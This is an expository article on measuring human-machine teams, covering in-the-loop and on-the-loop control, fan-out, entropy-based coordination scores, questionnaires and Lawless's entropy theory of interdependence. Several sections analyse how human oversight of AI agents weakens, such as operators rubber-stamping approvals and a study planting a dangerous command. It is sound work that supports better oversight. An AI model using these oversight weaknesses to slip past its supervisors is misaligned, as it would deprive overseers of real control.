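# Measuring human-machine interaction for safe, ethical and explainable teams

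## Human-machine teams and the proposal to measure them

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one machine that have different roles in a shared task and depend on each other's work. A rescuer and a drone that searches ahead for survivors can form such a team, as can a pilot and the software that helps fly the aircraft. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of these teams in defence, healthcare and industry. Machines make the teams faster, but their speed also means they could do harm before a person can step in.

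Some researchers therefore propose to quantify the interaction between team members, so that designers can prevent harm without giving up the speed. William Lawless of Paine College in Georgia and his colleagues, who are among them, argue that such teams need a mathematics of interdependence, which would describe how what one member can or should do depends on what the other does. The quantity to be measured depends first on what counts as a team.

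### Team, tool and group

The usual definition of a team comes from the psychology of human teams. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, adopts a 1992 definition under which a team is two or more people who pursue a shared goal in assigned roles, depend on one another, adapt as the work changes, and are members only for a limited time. The committee accepts a machine as a member if it takes on a role with responsibilities and can function interdependently. The machine need not resemble a person, and the committee thinks a person working with an animal may be the better comparison. People can keep control of a machine even when it is a full member of the team.

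Members of a team, unlike those of a group, have different roles and depend on one another. Ten clerks who each clear their own pile of forms work independently, so if one goes home, the other nine continue at the same rate. A pilot and a navigator are a team because the pilot cannot hold a good course if the navigator gets their position wrong.

Automation researchers once proposed that people must be able to observe what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute whether meeting all three requirements makes a machine a teammate rather than a tool.

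The National Academies distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation performs a function without continuous input from an operator, while an autonomous system can also respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A thermostat that turns on the heating at 18 degrees is automation, while a drone that finds its own way around a recently collapsed bridge shows some autonomy. Chen and colleagues instead call a system autonomous when it operates without human intervention. The Academies' definition suits teams better, because a teammate has to cope with whatever the other member does, which no programmer can fully anticipate.

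### In the loop and on the loop

The operator is the person who runs, supervises or shares control of the machine. An operator is "in the loop" if the machine acts only after they approve, and "on the loop" if it acts unless they stop it. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives an example of each. In a benefits office, software checks an applicant's documents and drafts a decision, which an official in the loop validates and signs. In a bank, software immediately blocks a suspicious payment, and an analyst on the loop can review and reverse the block.

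Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. They note that the two are adjacent on a widely used scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. But if the operator falls asleep, a level 5 system stops acting, while a level 6 system carries out every suggestion.

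The same person can hold both positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, the car brakes too quickly for the driver to approve or veto the action. The driver can at most adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

Definitions of a "human on the loop" differ for such fast systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, under US weapons policy, an operator on the loop can monitor a weapon and halt its attack. The National Academies use the phrase only for operations so fast or so numerous that nobody expects a person to intervene before an error occurs. The person can only switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. The phrase alone therefore does not establish whether the human can prevent an error or only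 limit the damage.

### What researchers have studied as teams

If interdependence is what makes a team, experiments on human-machine teams should include it. Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed such experiments in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* to see whether they do. They searched three databases for papers up to April 2025 and narrowed the 552 results to 53 papers, which reported 54 experimental studies with people and AI. Hughes then coded each study using a taxonomy of four kinds of interdependence from the psychology of human teams.

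| Kind of interdependence | How the members depend on each other | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each contributes without interacting with the others | 0 |
| Sequential | One must act before another can | 22 |
| Reciprocal | Two members go back and forth | 14 |
| Intensive | All members work jointly as a unit | 18 |

No study used the pooled kind, which is unsurprising because it resembles the example of the ten clerks with their ten piles. The largest cluster in the review consists of 18 studies of the sequential kind, in which one AI recommends and one person decides. In one of these studies, the AI proposed a label for a picture and the person chose the final label. The pictures ranged from easy objects, such as a church, to difficult breeds of dog. The person could have done the whole task alone, and Hughes and Habli found it hard to say how the AI was more than a tool. In another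 seven studies, such as those in which people and AI play the car-football game *Rocket League* on the same side, the members had interchangeable roles. The usual definition requires unique capabilities and an AI that people perceive as a teammate. Read strictly, it would exclude both sets, which make up 25 of the 54 studies, or 46 percent.

Hughes and Habli also observe that the field has not discussed what interdependence means in practice. However, their search found only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it missed work on "human-autonomy" teams and on "human-machine" teams, the term Lawless uses.

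The problem with recommend-then-decide is that the person depends on the machine's work but the machine doesn't depend on the person's. *Teams without teams* (2026) defines interdependence as the share of actions that build on another member's earlier contribution, and reciprocity as the share of linked pairs in which each member builds on the other's work. If the machine recommends and the person decides, one of the two actions builds on the other member's, so interdependence is 0.5. Reciprocity is 0 because the machine never builds on anything from the person. If the person objects and the machine revises its recommendation before the person decides, three of the four actions build on the other member's. Interdependence rises to 0.75 and reciprocity to 1, so this pair, unlike the first, is mutually dependent in the full sense.

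### The 2019 proposal

The proposal that interdependence needs a mathematics appears in compact form in Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams*, an introduction to a special issue of *AI Magazine*. Lawless wrote it with Ranjeev Mittu, Donald Sofge and Laura Hiatt of the US Naval Research Laboratory. Their starting point is speed. With hypersonic missiles and self-driving cars, they write, situations change faster than people can process them, so machines must work out what is going on and share it with their human teammates. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 did the first and not the second. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

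1. The best teams are highly interdependent.
2. A machine trained to work in a team knows its human partner's job in addition to its own.
3. Such a machine can therefore notice when the partner fails, and act.
4. So researchers must master interdependence mathematically if human-machine teams are to be efficient, safe and explainable.

The first premise is empirical, and Lawless and colleagues base it on a 2015 National Academies report on team science and a workshop paper by J. Cummings from the same year about teams of scientists. In a companion paper, *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams* (2019), Lawless adds his own comparison of the world's top oil firms and militaries. All of this evidence concerns people working with people, so the argument depends on a further, unstated conjecture that what holds for human teams also holds for mixed ones. Lawless and Moskowitz still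 pose this as a question in *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams* (2025), and the National Academies list it among the gaps in research.

Premise 2 is also a conjecture. The 2019 article states it as a fact about trained machines and cites for it only earlier work by three of the article's four authors.

Premise 3 mixes fact and conjecture. Machines that take over from an incapacitated partner do exist. One example in the article is a system, then entering service, that takes control of a fighter plane when the pilot blacks out under high gravitational forces. The conjecture is that a machine could use knowledge of its partner's job to take over from a train driver who speeds or a copilot who intends to crash, as on the Germanwings flight of 2015. The premise also depends on a decision people must make. According to the article, lives may be saved "if, and only if, we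 humans let a machine take over".

The fourth step is the conclusion, and its necessity is again conjecture. Lawless and colleagues recall that the social psychologist Edward Jones found the effects of interdependence "bewildering" in 1998. Cooke and Lawless (2021) report in *Effective human-artificial intelligence teaming* that they have since studied those effects in the laboratory. An editorial, *Interdisciplinary approaches to the structure and performance*, gives a further reason: team science has mostly gathered data on individuals as if each acted independently, and such data cannot reproduce the dependence between them. If so, adding up measurements of individual members will never measure the team. The 2019 article presents explainability as an expectation that a machine able to compute the situation it shares with its teammates should also be able to explain what it does.

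### Entropy, with a coin and a copy

Lawless's mathematics and much of the rival work build on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the engineer Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. In a simple example, someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen. A second person, the copier, watches and writes "heads" or "tails" on a slip of paper.

Before anyone sees the slip, the coin is as uncertain as a thing with two possible states can be. Its entropy is 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. In general, where p is the probability of each outcome,

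H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

For the fair coin this gives −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0, because it always lands heads.

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. Suppose X is the result of a fair coin toss and Y is what a copier writes on a slip to record it. If the copier always records the toss correctly, 0 bits of uncertainty remain. If the copier writes heads or tails at random, the full bit remains. If the copier gets one toss in ten wrong, about 0.47 bits remain.

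Mutual information is the difference, the amount by which the slip reduces uncertainty about the coin:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information is 1 bit for the faithful copier, 0 for the dozing one and about 0.53 for the one who sometimes errs. It also measures how much dependence between two things lowers their joint entropy. Two unrelated coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits, but the coin and its faithful copy have only 1, because whoever knows one knows the other. The 1-bit difference is the mutual information.

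Mutual information leaves out two things that matter for teams. It does not show who copied from whom, because it is the same in both directions, and it does not measure whether the copy is correct. A copier who always writes the opposite of what the coin shows still scores a full bit, because the reader can simply reverse the word. Lawless and colleagues themselves say that interdependence is "more than Shannon information" and compare it to waves that reinforce or cancel each other, though they too describe the best teams in terms of entropy.

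### Three meanings of "amount of interaction"

A measure of interaction could capture at least three quantities. The first is the time and attention that team members give each other, counted in minutes, glances or messages. The second is mutual dependence, or how much what one member can or should do depends on the other. The third is influence, or how different the outcome would have been if a member had contributed differently.

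People can hold the final decision in a human-machine team and still mostly follow the machine's recommendation. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), describes a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made every final decision on custody or rehabilitation, yet they frequently followed the rating. The briefing borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements.

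The three quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose the official in the benefits office receives 100 drafts a day, spends four minutes on each, and signs them all unchanged. The office then lets the software issue the 95 clear cases itself and refer only the five doubtful ones to the official, who spends ten minutes on each and corrects three. The official's time has fallen from 400 minutes a day to 50, and the share of decisions that wait for the official has fallen from 100% to 5%, but the number of outcomes the official changes has risen from none to three.

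Like a coin that always lands on the same side, a signature that never varies has an entropy of 0, so it shares no information with the outcome. The official was nevertheless in the loop throughout by Baum and Laux's definition, because no decision could be issued without the signature. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies their distinction to this case and concludes that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

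A count of corrections can also mislead. An official who signs 100 drafts unchanged may be inattentive, or may have read 100 good drafts. Baum and Laux similarly point out that when a person on the loop watches the machine and rightly leaves it alone, their vigilance doesn't change the output, but it would have stopped a bad one. To test whether the official is attentive, someone would have to include a faulty draft and see if the official corrects it.

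## Interaction measured by time, attention and coordination

The time people spend on a machine is easier to record than mutual dependence or influence. Robotics researchers have based several measures on this time, mainly to work out how many robots one person can operate.

### Neglect time, attention demand and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, consider what happens when an operator ignores a robot. The robot carries on for a while, but sooner or later it gets stuck or drifts off course, and its performance drops below some acceptable minimum. Neglect time (NT) is how long that takes. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working acceptably again. Two further measures follow from these:

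attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT

Attention demand is the share of an operator's time that one robot takes. Fan-out is its inverse, the number of robots the operator can run at once.

Suppose a search robot needs 20 seconds of instruction and then works alone for 100 seconds. Its attention demand is 20/120, or one sixth, and its fan-out is six. An operator who instructs six of these robots in turn finishes with the sixth after 120 seconds, just as the first needs attention again.

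With only one robot, the operator in this example has five sixths of their time free. Free time is hard to observe, because an operator who seems idle may be thinking about the robot. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest giving the operator a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and counting how much they complete. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues use a second task this way to measure how much neglect a robot tolerates.

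A robot that can work alone for longer does not always free the operator to manage more robots. Olsen and Goodrich imagine one that takes its instructions in formal logic. If it could work alone for 200 seconds but the instructions took 60 seconds to write, its fan-out would be 4.3, lower than the simpler robot's.

Olsen and Wood measured fan-out directly in *Fan-out* (2004). Eight people raced each other to find ten targets in a simulated maze. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were moving at any moment. The average was 1.46 with robots that stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 with robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 with robots that planned a path around them. With fewer obstacles, the average for the path-planning robots rose to 9.09. In earlier trials, some paid volunteers made little effort and kept fewer robots moving, so Olsen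 and Wood switched to races with cash prizes. Fan-out therefore depends on the task and the person as well as the robot.

A team with a higher fan-out can also get less work done. Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots and found that people kept 4.44 of them moving at the lowest speed but only 1.62 at five times that speed. Slow robots take longer to hit something, so the operator can neglect them for longer. But the fast robots together covered almost twice as much ground, calculated by multiplying the number of moving robots by their speed.

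### Waiting, switching and distrust

The schedule with six robots works only if they need help one after another. If two get stuck together, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 20 seconds on average, fan-out falls from six to 100/40 + 1, or 3.5. Switching between robots also takes time, because the operator has to recall what each one was doing. If that adds 5 seconds to every interaction, fan-out falls to 100/45 + 1, or about 3.2, so the operator can run three robots instead of six.

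Robots wait mainly because the operator is busy with another robot or has not noticed that anything is wrong. To compare the two causes, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on an attack mission. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Including waits in the calculation reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software that supported the operator.

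The smallest cut, 36 percent, came with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even operators on the loop, who were relieved of most routine work, overlooked drones that needed a new plan. Another version flagged upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are weak evidence.

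Distrust lowers fan-out too. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator, by placing a robot at random in the maze and timing it until it got stuck. The results were consistently too high because in practice people stepped in early, when they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get past an obstacle. If the operator in the example returns to each robot after 40 seconds instead of 100, fan-out falls to (20 + 40)/20, or three, although the robot is as capable as before.

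*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long the robot can work alone and how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the operator's estimate of that ability, the further actual fan-out falls below the limit. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. One way to work around the limits of attention is to command robots in groups. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found that this lets one person run more robots but makes it harder to observe and direct any single one.

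A more basic problem with fan-out as a measure of teamwork is that it falls as teammates depend more on each other. The score drops as a machine needs more of its operator's attention, so a machine that never needs a person would score best. A pilot and a navigator who talk constantly would score close to one, however well they flew. Fan-out is useful for staffing a control room, because it measures how many machines one person can supervise. Crandall (2009), who helped develop these measures, also considers neglect time and interaction time "not rich enough" on their own.

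Comparing figures across studies is risky. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) found in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* that researchers use "neglect tolerance" for several different things, including the time a machine works without intervention and the time it sits idle.

### Counting interventions

A simpler measure is intervention frequency, or how often the operator interacts with the machine. A low count is ambiguous, like the benefits official's 100 unchanged drafts, because the machine may be reliable or the operator may be away. Damacharla and colleagues list eye tracking among the ways to measure attention. It could show that the operator is looking at the screen, but not whether they are taking anything in.

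AI agents, programs that use tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages, now provide far more data on intervention than robot experiments did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times.

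Experienced users individually approve a smaller share of actions, which suggests they are handing over control, but they also interrupt more often, a sign of closer attention. Anthropic attributes both changes to a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, these users have moved from in the loop to on the loop. Part of the rise in interruptions may simply follow from the drop in approvals, though, because someone who can refuse an action at the prompt has less need to interrupt.

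The reasons for interrupting also vary, so the number of interruptions does not measure how many errors users caught. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had enough help to continue alone.

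A second measurement can help explain a fall in the number of interventions. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate would be surprising if the staff had merely stopped paying attention. However, because Anthropic makes the agent, its staff may have been better than most users at judging when to leave it alone.

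Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so this kind of oversight becomes less common in tasks where mistakes are harder to spot. These figures also come from Claude's classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff check the work later.

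Counts of human interventions also leave out the machine's requests for human input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. A measure of team interaction should include both human interventions and the machine's requests.

### Coordination as a pattern over time

Totals and averages omit the order of events, which can decide a team's result. Cooke, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and her colleagues study this with a simulated drone flown by a crew of three. The pilot controls speed, heading and altitude, the photographer sets the camera, and the navigator plans the route. They talk by headset or text chat and try to photograph targets on the ground. If the navigator tells the pilot about an altitude limit after the drone has passed the target, the message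 is useless but still included in the message count.

*Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* is one of several studies that use entropy to follow such a crew over time. It divides the activity into three layers: communication, controls and the vehicle itself. In outline, the researcher records the state of a layer at regular intervals, for example who is sending a message or which control someone is using. They then calculate the entropy of a short window of these records, move the window forward a step and calculate it again. The entropy is 0 bits if the pilot sends every message in the window, and 1.5 bits if the pilot sends half and the other two crew members send a quarter each. Over a whole mission these values form a curve, and a sudden change in it suggests that the crew is reorganising itself, perhaps because a screen has failed.

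Entropy on its own does not capture the order of messages within the window. Suppose two crews send nine messages each, three from every member. In the first crew, the navigator, pilot and photographer always take turns in that order. In the second, the order is navigator, navigator, pilot, pilot, photographer, photographer, navigator, photographer, pilot. Both windows have an entropy of 1.58 bits, although only the first crew follows a strict routine.

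Recurrence analysis distinguishes the two crews. The researcher lists every pair of moments at which the same member is sending, then calculates determinism, the share of these pairs that belong to a longer repeated sequence. Each crew has nine such pairs. In the first crew, all nine belong to repeated sequences, so determinism is 100 percent. In the second, no two senders follow each other in the same order twice, so determinism is 0.

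Cooke's group used the drone task to study how a machine teammate affects a crew. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) compared three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each. In the synthetic crews, the pilot was a computer model that exchanged text messages with two human teammates. In the control crews, the pilot was another participant. In the experimenter crews, a trained member of the research staff flew the drone and coordinated with the others in the way the researchers considered best.

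*Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports how these crews dealt with roadblocks, which were unexpected targets that the researchers added during a mission. The entropy scores showed that the synthetic crews were rigid and reorganised less. They overcame fewer roadblocks than the experimenter crews but did about as well as the control crews, so rigid coordination did not put them behind ordinary human crews on this test. The experimenter crews' success does not prove that flexibility helped, because their pilot also knew the task far better than a newcomer.

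Grimm, Gorman and colleagues later studied failures more directly. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, they ran two experiments in which the automation or the supposedly autonomous teammate failed during a mission. A hidden person played the teammate, so the researchers could control how it failed. They then correlated measures of the crew's response over time with its performance. This is a better use of such scores than ranking crews from rigid to flexible, because a crew has much more reason to reorganise after its autopilot fails than during a routine mission.

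A rigid pattern may also come from the people. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes an experiment in which the third crew member was always human, but the researchers told some participants that this person was working remotely and others that it was a synthetic agent. In preliminary observations, crews ignored the supposed machine and sent it terser messages. The label alone changed the coordination, so the software is not necessarily the cause of a mixed crew's poor score.

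The layers can also overlap. When the pilot turns a dial, both the control record and the vehicle record change. *Exploring Dynamic Influences on Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* had to merge some layers because their entropies were too closely correlated to treat separately. Scores based on timing also don't measure what people say. A navigator who promptly sends the wrong altitude at every target produces the same curve as one who sends the right altitude.

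### Asking the people in the team

Questionnaires can capture things that logs of messages and clicks do not, such as whether a person felt that the machine supported them. In *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed*, Asiala and McCarthy (2024) distinguish questionnaires about stable traits, such as conscientiousness or a preference for working in groups, from questionnaires about a particular team, such as how cohesive it is or how capable its members think it is. Only the team questionnaires can detect a change in the team when the machine changes.

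Researchers usually score a whole team by taking the average, the spread or the lowest of its members' answers. In a team of one person and one machine, only the person answers, so the average and the lowest score are the same, the spread is always zero, and the team's score is one person's opinion of the team.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues developed two questionnaires in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026). The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 items about the partner's behaviour in a single task, such as whether it made its aims clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items, three each on the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's contribution. People answer on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers tested the questionnaires on 409 people in three studies: 94 students who played a card game, 182 people who checked facts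 with a chatbot, and 133 drivers who used Tesla's route planner.

The card game was *Hanabi*, in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from their partner. Each student played with another person, with a program that followed rules derived from human play, and with a program that had learned the game by playing with the rule-based one. Their average cooperativity ratings were 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for the rule-based program and 2.4 for the program that had learned. The scale clearly distinguishes a bad partner. The smaller gap between the person and the rule-based program is harder to interpret, because the researchers told the students whether their partner was human just before they filled in the questionnaire. That label could well account for some of the gap, given how the drone crews responded to a supposed machine.

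The parts of the teaming scale differ greatly in reliability. Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how consistently a set of items measures the same thing, averaged 0.93 for the cooperativity scale, and researchers commonly regard 0.7 as acceptable. For the three items about the person's own contribution, alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.78 and reached 0.7 in only one of seven conditions. This weakness matters for a teaming scale because mutual dependence requires the machine to rely on the person as well. The cooperativity ratings also correlated strongly with how competent people thought the partner was, so a high score may reflect a capable tool as much as a cooperative partner. Attig and colleagues did not give the teaming scale to the Tesla drivers because they considered a route planner to have too little agency to be a teammate.

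### An operator who approves everything within a second

Suppose an agent works for 60 seconds at a time and then asks for permission to continue. One operator takes 20 seconds to read each request, while another clicks "approve" within a second. If all the requests that day are harmless, both operators approve everything.

The second operator scores much higher on fan-out. With an interaction time of 1 second and a neglect time of 60 seconds, they could apparently run 61 agents, while the careful operator could run four. Interaction time is supposed to be the time needed to restore acceptable performance, and a blind click restores nothing, but applying that definition requires somebody to detect unacceptable performance. Olsen and Wood counted a robot in their maze as active as long as it was moving. By that criterion, an agent that is deleting the wrong files is also active.

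Both operators have an intervention count of zero, and a survey of actions with a person in the loop would include all of their approvals. The second operator might well praise the agent on a questionnaire, having had no trouble with it. Response times are more informative, because the careful operator takes longer over long or unusual requests, while the other's response time hardly varies. A second can still be long enough if the command is short and familiar, or if the operator has been following the agent's work and knows what it will ask.

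Real approval data have the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans an agent presents. Users evidently read some of what they approve. But plans leave more room for disagreement than routine commands, so the difference between the two rates does not measure inattention.

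Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers to measure how often people refuse a dangerous permission request. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what, and they were working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session compares different people, and those who click fastest may be more likely to reach a fiftieth request.

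The same method could distinguish the two operators in the example, but it would take more than one planted fault, because even an operator who catches nine faults in ten will occasionally miss one. With three planted faults, that operator would miss all of them only once in a thousand times, and an operator who caught faults at the testers' average rate would catch all three about once in 400.

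## Interdependence as a fall in entropy

Fan-out, message patterns and approval rates measure how much people and machines interact, but not what they need from each other. Robot designers have found a practical way to list those needs for each step of a job. Lawless is looking for a single quantity instead, and argues that we can recognise the best teams by the low entropy of their structure.

### Listing who needs whom

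*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) begins with the knowledge, skills and resources that each step of a job requires. A team member who lacks any of these depends on help for that step. The paper defines interdependence as the set of relationships through which members manage these dependencies. A dependency is hard if the job can't go ahead without help, and soft if help would only make the work faster or more reliable. For example, a teammate who mentions that it has started to rain is meeting a soft dependency. Help can also create new dependencies. A blind person needs a guide dog to find the way, and the dog then needs the person to tell it where to go.

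In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) compare teamwork to a duet, in which each player reads the same notes as a soloist would but also has to follow the other. An older requirement holds that people should be able to observe, predict and direct a machine. Johnson and Vera apply it in both directions, so the machine should also be able to observe and predict the person. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that shows its owner which areas are clean and how long the job will take, and lets the owner schedule it.

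To find out what a team needs, the designer fills in an interdependence analysis table. For each step, the designer rates how well one member could perform it and how much another could help, then works out what each must be able to observe, predict or direct. Johnson and colleagues did this for a 2013 competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which remote operators worked with a simulated humanoid robot. One task involved picking up a hose:

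| Step | Robot | Operator | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take steps without falling | Can do it | Can't help, because signals take at least half a second | Reliable walking software |
| Recognise the hose | Can't do it | Must help | The operator sees the robot's video and marks the hose's position for it |
| Position the hand | Can do it, but not reliably | Can make it more reliable | The operator sees the planned arm position in advance and can change it |
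| Check the grasp | Can't do it | Must help | The operator can view the hand from any side and correct it |

The table also helped explain why the robot kept failing when it replayed a script of a successful grasp. The replay gave the operator no chance to check the grasp. The designers first let the operator go through the script step by step, and later added the option to change, repeat or skip steps. In the five hose runs of the competition, the team used 50 scripts. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

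Johnson's team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39, but the 26 entries differed in much besides their design method, so the result doesn't isolate the method's effect. The table also depends on the designer's judgement. It doesn't produce a total, so it can't show whether a team with one hard dependency is more interdependent than a team with three soft ones.

### Fewer degrees of freedom

In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022), Lawless proposes a quantity that would apply to any team. He argues that the members of a well-fitted team lose degrees of freedom, the ways they can vary separately. Suppose a rescuer and a drone can each search the left or right side of a street, which allows four arrangements. If the drone always takes the side the rescuer leaves, only two remain. When all arrangements are equally likely, entropy is the base-2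 logarithm of their number, so it falls from 2 bits to 1.

In *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)*, Lawless (2020) extends this to the limiting case of a perfect team. As the team's degrees of freedom fall to one, their logarithm falls to zero, so its structure would produce no entropy.

In a calm, stable team, which Lawless describes as being in its "ground" state, the entropy of the whole is at or below the sum of its parts:

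S(whole) ≤ S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

In the "excited" state, it is at or above the sum:

S(whole) ≥ S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

A team is in the excited state when its members quarrel, work independently or let emotion take over. Lawless gives the example of the August 2021 US drone strike in Afghanistan, which killed an innocent man and several children. He also applies the second inequality to the Uber test car and its operator, because they never became a team.

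He connects structure with results through free energy, the energy a team has available for work. Structural entropy production is the entropy a team produces in holding itself together, for example when members settle who does what or resolve a dispute. Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor (2023), in *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*, want to minimize this to leave more free energy for the task. Maximum entropy production is the greatest output the team can then direct at the task. In these terms, novices waste much of their energy on unfocused effort, while experts can apply nearly all of it to the problem.

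Lawless expresses the trade-off as

Δ(structure) × Δ(performance) ~ C

where Δ is the uncertainty in the entropy produced and C is a constant. The formula resembles a law about waves: a very short sound contains a wide range of frequencies, while a sound with one pure frequency has to last a long time.

Lawless takes the formula to mean that performance rises as structural costs fall. But as he defines the symbols, it relates uncertainty about structure to uncertainty about performance. If the first halves, the second doubles. The best-fitted team would then have the least predictable results, which is a problem if the team has to be safe.

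This problem disappears if both terms are amounts, but a fixed supply of free energy would then fix their sum rather than their product. With 10 units of energy, a team that cuts the energy used by its structure from 4 to 2 raises its output from 6 to 8. If the product stays at 24, the same cut raises output from 6 to 12. Measurements could show whether the sum or the product is constant, if researchers agreed on what to measure.

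### Spare members, mergers, spies and new teammates

Lawless draws several predictions from the theory. A team should have the fewest members who can do the job, because extra members reduce both interdependence and output. A merger should succeed if the new partner supplies something the firm lacks and the combined structure produces less entropy. A good spy should fit in so well that the team's structural entropy does not rise.

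He also predicts that nobody can work out in advance whether B or C will be the better teammate for A. Teams therefore have to try people out and replace those who don't fit. People can identify the best teams by their results but cannot copy them.

The prediction about spies limits how useful the measure could be for safety. If a skilled infiltrator leaves structural entropy unchanged, a low value can't show that every member is trustworthy. A crew with a malicious copilot might score as well as a loyal crew until the attack.

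The prediction about spare members also needs a qualification, because whether a member is superfluous depends on which emergencies count as part of the job. A copilot may have little to do on a calm flight but is essential if the pilot falls ill. Lawless himself notes, in his summary of the Uber investigation, that the company increased its risk by disconnecting a redundant safety system.

### The comparison with quantum theory

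Lawless has long compared interdependence with quantum physics, and his 2019 paper divides interdependence into three effects. The first is bistability, as in a drawing that people can see as a vase or as two faces, but not as both at once. A cook and a waiter likewise see different sides of the same busy evening. The second is a measurement problem. If a researcher questions the cook and the waiter separately, their answers may show no correlation even though each depends on the other's work. The third is non-factorability, where nobody can neatly divide the outcome between the participants, as in a difficult court case.

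According to the theory, people deal with such situations through debate. Lawless's main case is a dispute between two US agencies over closing radioactive waste tanks. He models the dispute as an oscillation between two opposing positions. The agencies argued for almost seven years, until a citizens' advisory board pressed them to act.

The 2019 paper also compares interdependence with entanglement, in which a pair of quantum particles can be described completely but neither particle can be on its own. If two particles are not entangled, physicists can describe them with a tensor product, which combines a separate description of each. Lawless and Moskowitz (2025) develop the comparison. They conclude that no tensor product can represent interdependence, and they suggest modelling society as a set of coupled oscillators. Later that year, Lawless returned to the limits of classical team science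 in *Interdependent Human-Machine Teams*.

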